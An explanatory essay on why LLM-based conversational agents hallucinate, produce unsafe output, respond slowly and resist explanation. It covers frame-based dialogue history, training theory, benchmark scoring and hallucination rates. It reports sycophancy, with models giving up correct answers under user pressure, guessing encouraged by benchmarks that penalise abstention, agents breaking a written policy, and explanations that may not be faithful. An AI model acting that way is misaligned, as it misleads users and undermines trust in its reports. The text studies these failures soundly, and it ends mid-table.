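# Hallucination, unsafe output, delay and explainability in conversational agents built on large language models

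## What changed when language models took over the conversation?

A conversational agent ("agent" for short) is a program that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. Examples include phone assistants such as Apple's Siri, the chat windows on airline websites, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. For decades, designers assembled agents from separate parts and wrote most of the replies in advance. Since about 2022, they have mostly turned to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to answer people.

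Large language models made conversational agents fluent and able to talk about almost anything. They also brought four problems: agents state falsehoods, sometimes say harmful things, take time to compute a reply, and cannot readily show why they said what they said. All four come from how an LLM produces a reply, which is easiest to see by comparing it with the older design.

### One request in the older design

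*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook on language processing, traces the older design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. GUS is built around the frame, which works like a form. A frame for booking a flight has slots for details such as the origin, destination and date, and each slot accepts one type of value. The agent fills in the form and then acts on it.

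Suppose a passenger phones an airline and says "move my flight to Friday". A speech recogniser first turns the sound into text and attaches a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the transcription is to be right. The language-understanding part then extracts the domain (air travel), the intent, or what the user wants done (change a flight), and the slot values (Friday as the new date). The simplest systems did this with handwritten patterns, such as a list of phrasings that all mean "set an alarm". Most systems used classifiers trained on hand-labelled sentences.

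Next, a tracker updates the dialogue state, which records every slot the user has filled so far and the kind of move the user has just made, such as a request, a confirmation or a denial. After the passenger's first sentence, the state holds an intent and a date, and the slot for the booking reference is empty.

The dialogue policy reads the state and picks the next action. In early commercial systems the policy was to ask questions until the form was full, query the database and report back, so here it would ask for the booking reference. More careful policies also dealt with doubt. Jurafsky and Martin give a scheme with three thresholds on the recogniser's confidence, α < β < γ:

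- Below α, the agent rejects what it heard and says that it did not understand.
- From α to β, it confirms outright: "You want to fly on Friday. Is that correct?"
- From β to γ, it works the value into its next question: "Which booking would you like to move to Friday?"
- Above γ, it carries on without confirming.

The last step is choosing the wording. In the simplest systems, a designer wrote a template, such as "Your flight is now on [date] at [time]", and the program filled the gaps. Some later systems learned their phrasing from example sentences, but they could also generate a sentence with placeholders and let the program insert the actual names and values.

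### What the older design did badly

In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) wanted to replace hand-built policies with policies learned from data, partly because writing them by hand was laborious and partly because speech recognition errors disrupted those policies.

The fault most familiar to users was that agents could not answer questions their designers had not foreseen. If the passenger asks whether a cello can travel in the cabin on Friday, and no designer planned for that, the question matches no intent. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) observed in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that agents built for one domain typically answered such questions with a generic apology.

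Misreadings by older agents were hard to correct. A user who has been misheard will repeat the sentence louder, more slowly and with exaggerated stress ("I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston"), and Jurafsky and Martin report that recognisers handle such corrections worse than ordinary speech. Asking for confirmation at every step would catch more errors but make the conversation slow and awkward. An older agent could also mislead the user, for example by recording 11:30 when the user said 10:30 and then clearly confirming the wrong appointment. But the range of such errors was limited, because the agent could only put a wrong value into a sentence of a known form.

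### From scripts to models that write their own replies

Programs that chat about anything developed separately from frame-based systems. They began with ELIZA in 1966, which matched patterns in the user's typing and returned set responses. Frame-based systems dominated industry for more than thirty years and reached a mass audience on phones around 2010. The two approaches merged once a single neural network could learn to converse from examples.

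Google's Meena, the chatbot that Adiwardana and colleagues presented in 2020, shows the mechanism in a simple form. Its designers trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation to do one thing, which was to predict the next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and Meena's vocabulary held about 8,000 of them. Given the conversation so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. For a context *c* and a reply of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product of such steps:

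P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

This calculation uses no intents, slots or database, yet it produced surprisingly good conversation. Human judges scored replies on whether they made sense and whether they were specific to what the other person had said. The full version of Meena averaged 79% across the two criteria, and people averaged 86%. The second criterion was necessary because a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time.

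The network can only use text that fits in its context window, the stretch of text it takes as input. Meena's window held at most seven turns, where a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by the user or the agent. The window of BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in 2022, held 2,048 tokens. Windows are now far larger, but text that no longer fits still has no influence on the reply unless something puts it back. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the 2020 paper on the first BlenderBot, already listed repetition, contradiction and forgetfulness among the failures of its own models.

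Google's LaMDA had up to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, compared with Meena's 2.6 billion. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found in *LaMDA* that scale alone improved the conversation, but safety and agreement with known sources remained far below human performance. They improved both by training the model further on replies that people had labelled and by giving it access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. BlenderBot 3 took a similar approach, combining a modular design with a single network. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) kept a sequence of modules that chose whether to search the internet, wrote the query, looked up memories of the user and composed the reply. Apart from the search engine itself, a single network ran all the modules, and codes in its input indicated which task to perform.

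The remaining step was to change the training goal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, further in three stages. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

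OpenAI built ChatGPT with the same method, applied to dialogues. In its November 2022 launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that the model sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers, and that in the reinforcement stage "there's currently no source of truth". The reward model reflects what raters prefer, and raters can prefer a wrong answer. OpenAI also wrote that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. In the older design, developers set rules for when to ask.

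### The same request in an LLM agent

Today's agents add tools to the chat model. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents at a simulated airline desk, whose rules show how an agent should handle a request such as "move my flight to Friday".

The model's input begins with the system prompt, in which the designer sets out the agent's role and rules. At this airline, it is a policy document in ordinary English. Descriptions of the available tools come with it, followed by the conversation so far. Many agents also use retrieval, which means looking up documents first and having the model write its reply from them. From this text, the model generates either a message to the passenger or a tool call, a short piece of text that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model therefore chooses tools through next-token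 generation, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes in describing the same test.

The policy requires a user ID and a reservation ID, so the model should first ask for both and then look up the reservation. If the ticket is basic economy, the policy forbids changing the flight, and the model should refuse and look for another solution, such as cancelling and rebooking where the rules permit. Otherwise, it should search for Friday flights on the same route, present the details, ask how the passenger wants to pay or receive a refund, and wait for an explicit yes before generating the call that changes the booking.

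The policy document warns the model that "the API does not check these for the agent", referring to the rules on changing flights and the software behind the tools. If the model issues the call for a basic-economy ticket despite the rules, the software will not stop it on those grounds.

| What has to be settled | Older design | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the passenger wants | A pattern or classifier picks from the designer's list of intents | The model works from the passenger's own words, with no fixed list |
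| What the passenger has said so far | A form with named slots | The transcript in the context window |
| Whether to ask, confirm or act | A policy, often with rules and thresholds that the designer set | The model generates a question or a tool call, guided by written instructions |
| Whether the rules allow the change | Program code | Code for some rules, the model's reading of the prompt for the rest |
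| How to word the reply | Usually a template | The model, token by token |

Designers still write the prompt, choose the tools and decide which rules to put into code. At the simulated airline, the code rejects any payment method missing from the passenger's profile, whatever the model generates. Rules written in the prompt constrain the model less reliably. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. The policy clearly affected the model's behavior, but two in three tasks failed even with it in place. Results also varied between runs. On simpler retail tasks, the same model succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but the chance that it would complete a task on all eight attempts was below 25%. In one failed task, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an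 order. The policy said to collect all the items first, because the exchange tool works only once per order, but the model exchanged one item straight away and could not then exchange the other.

Those scores are now out of date. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 54% on the airline tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, using different agent software, and models have improved a great deal since. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) still describes agents for such tasks in terms of tools, a database and a written policy, and how reliably models follow such a policy remains an open question. A survey by Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents*, identifies long conversations as a weak point because models lose track of the user's aims and the policy as the conversation goes on.

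### Where the four problems come from

A passenger who asks about the cello will now usually get an answer, even when the prompt, the database and any retrieved pages don't contain one. A hallucination is a claim that the model presents as fact but that neither its sources nor real-world facts support. Generation favours tokens that are probable in the context, and a false baggage rule can be as probable as the true one. Unless the designer adds a check, the system doesn't compare the finished sentence with any evidence.

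The same openness also allows harmful replies, such as dangerous advice or abuse. An agent that speaks only in templates can insult a passenger only if someone wrote the insult into a template, whereas an LLM can in principle produce any sequence of tokens. With LaMDA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to review before launch, so designers have to adjust the model's tendencies and check its output.

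Delay, or latency, is the time from the end of the user's turn to the start of the agent's reply. A template is ready as soon as the policy picks it, but an LLM has to process its whole context and then run the network again for each new token. Each tool call adds another round of generation. After the passenger gives a reservation number, the airline agent has to generate at least two calls, one to fetch the reservation and one to search for flights, and wait for both results before it can tell the passenger about a Friday flight. Yao and colleagues left some planning methods out of their test partly because these might be too slow to help a user in real time.

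Language models made conversational agents more opaque by removing the explicit state and policy. If the older system moved the wrong flight, an engineer could open the log and read the recogniser's output, its confidence score, the slots filled and the action selected by the policy. The classifiers inside could be obscure too, since many were neural networks, but an engineer could read what passed between them. An LLM agent leaves a transcript and a list of tool calls, which record what it did but not the calculations over billions of parameters that led to it. The passenger can ask the agent why it moved the flight and will get a fluent answer. But the agent produces that answer by the same next-token process as everything else it says, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the action rather than merely sounding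 reasonable.

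## Why do conversational agents state things that are not true?

An agent can answer the passenger's question about the cello incorrectly in several ways. Suppose the airline has given the agent its baggage page, which allows a cello in the cabin if the passenger buys a second seat.

- The agent can contradict the page: "Cellos have to travel in the hold."
- It can add something that no source supports: "Yes, with a second seat, and you'll board first."
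- It can contradict an earlier turn. Having told the passenger that Friday is full, it offers: "I can put you on the 14:20 on Friday."
- It can invent an action or a policy: "I've booked the second seat, and our musicians' policy lets you cancel it free of charge." The agent made no booking, and the airline has no such policy.

Each error takes different evidence to catch. A reader can spot the first by checking the baggage page. That page does not mention boarding, so the second has to be checked against other sources, and the claim could even turn out to be true. Checking sentences one at a time will miss the third. *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test set of whole dialogues, gives the similar case of an agent that reports no trains available and then offers one at a specific time. The invented booking can be detected only by comparing the reply with the log of tool calls.

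Researchers do not agree on which of these to call hallucinations. An older scheme calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text and extrinsic if the text neither supports nor contradicts it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews the later proposals, including one from Augenstein and colleagues to separate hallucination from factual error. They judge factual errors against an outside authority and hallucinations only against the evidence the model was supposed to use. *HalluLens* (2025) keeps the older terms but judges extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data. The same sentence can therefore count as a hallucination in one study and a correct answer in another.

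### Errors that come from learning to predict text

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known theoretical account of the problem, with this example. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

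False statements in the training text are one obvious cause, but the account covers what would happen if that text contained no errors. It applies to the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to answer people.

The argument compares two tasks, generating a valid statement and recognising one. Take all the plausible statements and divide them into a valid set *V* and a set of errors *E*. For the recognition task, build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, so that they are all valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test. It marks a statement as valid if the probability it assigns to that statement exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

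error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in recognition) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The proof considers separately the two ways a model can fail the recognition test: accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. The statement appears in the test with a probability of 1/(2|*E*|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test presents it. If the model rejects true statements, their probabilities are below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does, but very little of it can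 go to true statements, because each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to false statements.

A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has to name a person's birthday that never appears in its training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about which is right, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

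### Facts that appear only once

Researchers can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text, even though nobody can list them. Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays people later ask about will be missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once indicates how much is missing, but the model may well have memorised some of those facts.

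The full theorem subtracts corrections from the 20%. These total about one percentage point plus δ when there are a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model gets close to the floor, so the estimate is not much too low. The floor is near zero for capital cities because the training text repeats them constantly, and models do in fact rarely get them wrong.

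Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the model less calibrated. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, as expected from the δ in the formula.

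The theorem about single appearances rests on strong assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of every other answer, so no pattern helps a model predict it. Each fact can be written in only one way, and the questions people ask resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that more realistic conditions would mostly raise the error rate. The assumption that the model is calibrated matters more, because a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors. They argue that a base model will be close to calibrated, because if scaling some of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training has not finished.

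Language models make some errors for reasons other than missing facts. They have been notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In another of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, although the word has only one. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

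### Is hallucination inevitable?

The strongest claims that hallucination is inevitable come from computability theory. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that, for some possible set of correct answers, any language model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million characters long, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. Their theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so it cannot be used to predict how often an actual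 agent will hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. One of them, Santosh Vempala, said in a talk on the paper that later training could in principle bring the rate down to zero.

But the program in this example resembles the older agents, which were reliable because they could not say anything new. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) presents this trade-off between reliability and saying new things as a theorem. It defines innovation as the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data, and proves that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Adding training data does not remove the problem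 as long as the model innovates. The result assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but describes arithmetic poorly, because a model that has learned to add can produce a sum it has never seen that is likely to be correct.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, gives the example of a machine that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. It should not reply "I don't know" when someone asks for 1 × 2. People want it to generalise from what it has learned, but no finite experience guarantees that it will always do so correctly. Xu adds that a second model trained to catch the errors would also have to generalise, and would make mistakes of its own.

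These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Bowen Xu agrees that a model could avoid many errors by admitting ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues agree that a model that must always answer will make some errors. They differ over how often an agent can decline to answer and still be useful. An agent answering questions about an airline's baggage rules can probably decline quite often, since it can always refer the passenger to a person.

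### Why the later training does not remove the guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods, and false statements have become much less common. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

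The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers, with the addition that the question itself must state the penalty. Let *t* be the confidence that the examiner wants before anyone answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

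points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence a guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning any penalty. The lower half of the table shows how much the marking matters by giving the scores for those same answers under three rules.

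| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%. It had scored lower at first because it guessed less often.

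Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Developers are known to choose models by such scores, and the scores plausibly affect how readily a model guesses. The evidence for this effect is indirect, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under the two marking schemes. Better marking may also not be enough. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

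### Unsupported claims in the training conversations

The argument so far would apply to any program that generates text. Conversation adds other causes. One is that people do not stick to their sources when they chat.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three collections of human conversations used to train agents. In each, the speakers had a passage about the topic and were supposed to convey its contents. Two linguists read 200 replies from each collection and judged whether the passage supported them. Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on the conversations, and the same linguists judged 200 replies from each model. The figures give the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

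| Collection | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned this behaviour and amplified it. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 designed to stay close to its source passage, did much better on Wizard of Wikipedia. However, 42% of its replies there were uncooperative, mostly because it copied chunks of the passage whether or not they suited the conversation.

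These rates look alarming partly because Dziri and colleagues counted any reply that the passage did not fully support as a hallucination, even if it was true. They included opinions and feelings, so "I've always loved the cello" would count. Most of the human hallucinations were personal statements of this kind, which are harmless between two people but odd from a program that hasn't had the experiences it describes.

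The percentages date from 2022 and describe models far weaker than today's. The same mechanism may still affect current agents, because developers train them on example replies written by people, who can draw on facts that the model does not have. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on facts new to the model first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

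### Questions that assume something false

A passenger may ask an airline's conversational agent, "How do I claim the free cello allowance on Friday flights?" when the airline has no such allowance. The agent should say that the allowance doesn't exist. But the model predicts its reply from text that includes the question, and instructions for claiming an allowance follow more naturally from that question than a correction does.

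Some false premises are hard to notice even for a well-informed model. If a question assumes that a novelist won a prize before the prize existed, the model has to compare two dates that the question does not mention. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested leading models on questions that need several such steps, and the models struggled across countries, subjects and types of reasoning. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in models that take images as well as text. Training on examples of false premises significantly improved recognition, so the weakness is at least partly due to what models have been trained on.

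An agent can also mislead users by wrongly challenging their assumptions. An airline agent that disputes a real allowance, for example, misleads the passenger as much as one that confirms an allowance that doesn't exist. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking premises badly makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

### The pull to agree with the user

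Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to go along with what the user appears to believe or prefer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines the factual kind as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user seems to support it. For example, an agent correctly tells a passenger the rule on cellos, the passenger replies, "No, I'm sure cellos go free", and the agent apologises and changes its answer.

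Conversational agents sometimes state falsehoods because they agree with a user's mistaken belief. The usual explanation is that they are trained on human ratings, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes this explanation in its title. Training an agent to sound warm can strengthen its tendency to agree, and when the user's belief is a delusion, agreement can do more harm than just spreading a wrong fact.

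How often a model gives in to a user depends heavily on the model and on the kind of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer on 32.8% of the screened questions after a user stated one, and on 38.6% after the user objected without giving a reason. After the same objection, Mistral-7B switched on 10.7% and Google's Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%. All three models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between them are more informative than any one rate.

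Newer models can also be misled by wrong suggestions in a question. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of adding such suggestions, which reduced accuracy by 7%, 11% and 34% relative to the starting level. Skill at the task offered only weak protection. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the most accurate models without interference, but they were highly vulnerable to wrong suggestions that came with a model-written justification. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant.

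An agent is sometimes right to give way to a user. It has to rely on users for much of its information, such as a passenger's new travel date. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* treats factual sycophancy as a failure of this ordinary process, in which the model gives the user's assertion too much weight as evidence. When a source that looked reliable contradicted the user within the same prompt, models agreed more often with the source, which is hard to explain as simple deference to the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a model's own uncertainty matters. A model that was almost evenly split between two answers has some reason to switch when a user objects, so a test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy will overstate the problem.

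Objections can also lead a model to correct a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) compared how often models gave up correct answers under pressure with how often they corrected wrong ones. When the reply was too short for the model to finish its reasoning, the two behaviors were linked, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had room to reason, the behaviors were no longer linked, and models corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones.

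An uncorrected false statement stays in the transcript, and the model predicts its next reply from text that includes it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe such early errors in *HalluHard* as cascading through the later turns of a dialogue.

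## How often are they wrong, and how is that counted?

Published hallucination rates for leading models run from about 4% to above 30%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% on one test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 30% on another, even with a web search tool. Opus 4.5 is an older model, from late 2025, but much of the gap arises because the tests divide by different totals. The 4% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not get right, while the 30% is mostly a share of the claims for which Opus cited a source, so neither rate is the chance that a user's next question will get a false answer.

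### What a rate of 4% means

The lower figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions based on academic and industry sources. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model answers without looking anything up, and another language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

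Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures based on those marks:

- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- net score = (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions, on a scale from −100 to 100
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate does not show how often the model fails.

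Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between them is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12%. It partially answered or declined the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

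Carbon's net score is outside the top three, so it is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon therefore gets at most about 65% of the questions right. The table compares Fable with Carbon at 65% accuracy and at an assumed 50%. The last two rows apply the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% right | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 50% right |
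|---|---|---|---|
| Right, per 1,000 questions | 790 | 650 | 500 |
| Wrong | 120 | 14 | 20 |
| Declined or partly answered | 90 | 336 | 480 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Wrong, as a share of full answers | 13% | 2% | 4% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 67 | 64 | 48 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | 43 | 61 | 44 |

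The same 120 wrong answers from Fable can appear as 12%, 13% or 57%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable suits a research assistant whose user checks the answers and loses more from a missing answer than from a wrong one. Carbon suits an agent that tells passengers about baggage rules or patients about doses, when no one checks its replies but a person can take over. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon is the better choice as long as it answers about half the questions correctly.

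A low rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Models of that size hold far fewer facts than Fable, so they probably achieve these rates by declining most questions.

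Models have improved a great deal on this test. At the launch of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable's 67 is on a different set of questions, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the change of questions cannot explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

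A language model wrote the questions for the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and a language model now marks the answers. The tested models could also have been trained on the published questions. That seems to have had little effect, because the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### What a rate of 30% means

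AA-Omniscience consists of single questions, each with one right answer. In HalluHard, a test from February 2026, Fan and colleagues instead had models write long answers with citations over several turns. They prepared 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. The questions on academic research came from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000.

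Each conversation had three turns. The model answered the opening question, and a second language model playing the user wrote two follow-up questions. Every question came with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim in the text.

A judging program then split the answers into individual claims and took up to five from each answer. For each claim, it searched the web in up to five rounds, opened the full text of promising sources, including PDFs, and checked whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. A source that supported only part of a claim did not count as support. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the questions were required to have answers that do not change over time.

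To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed on whether the source was real for 93.5% of claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 92.5%. The judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% and 87.9% respectively. SAFE, an older judging method that reads only search-engine snippets, matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%. Because the judge disagreed with the students about support on about one claim in eight, differences of a few points between models mean little. The students did not check its verdicts on law, medicine or programming.

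The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
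| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, however, Opus did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse at law.

The averages also combine two ways of counting. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that failed. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for software packages and functions that do not exist, and counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained even one invented function. Without programming, the average falls from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

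### Missing sources and unsupported claims

A user can find out that a source doesn't exist by searching for its title, but has to read a real source to find out that it doesn't support a claim. Fan and colleagues counted these two failures separately for the research questions. The first three columns of figures show their results as percentages of claims.

| | Source missing or wrongly cited | Claim unsupported | Either failure | Real source, unsupported claim |
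|---|---|---|---|---|
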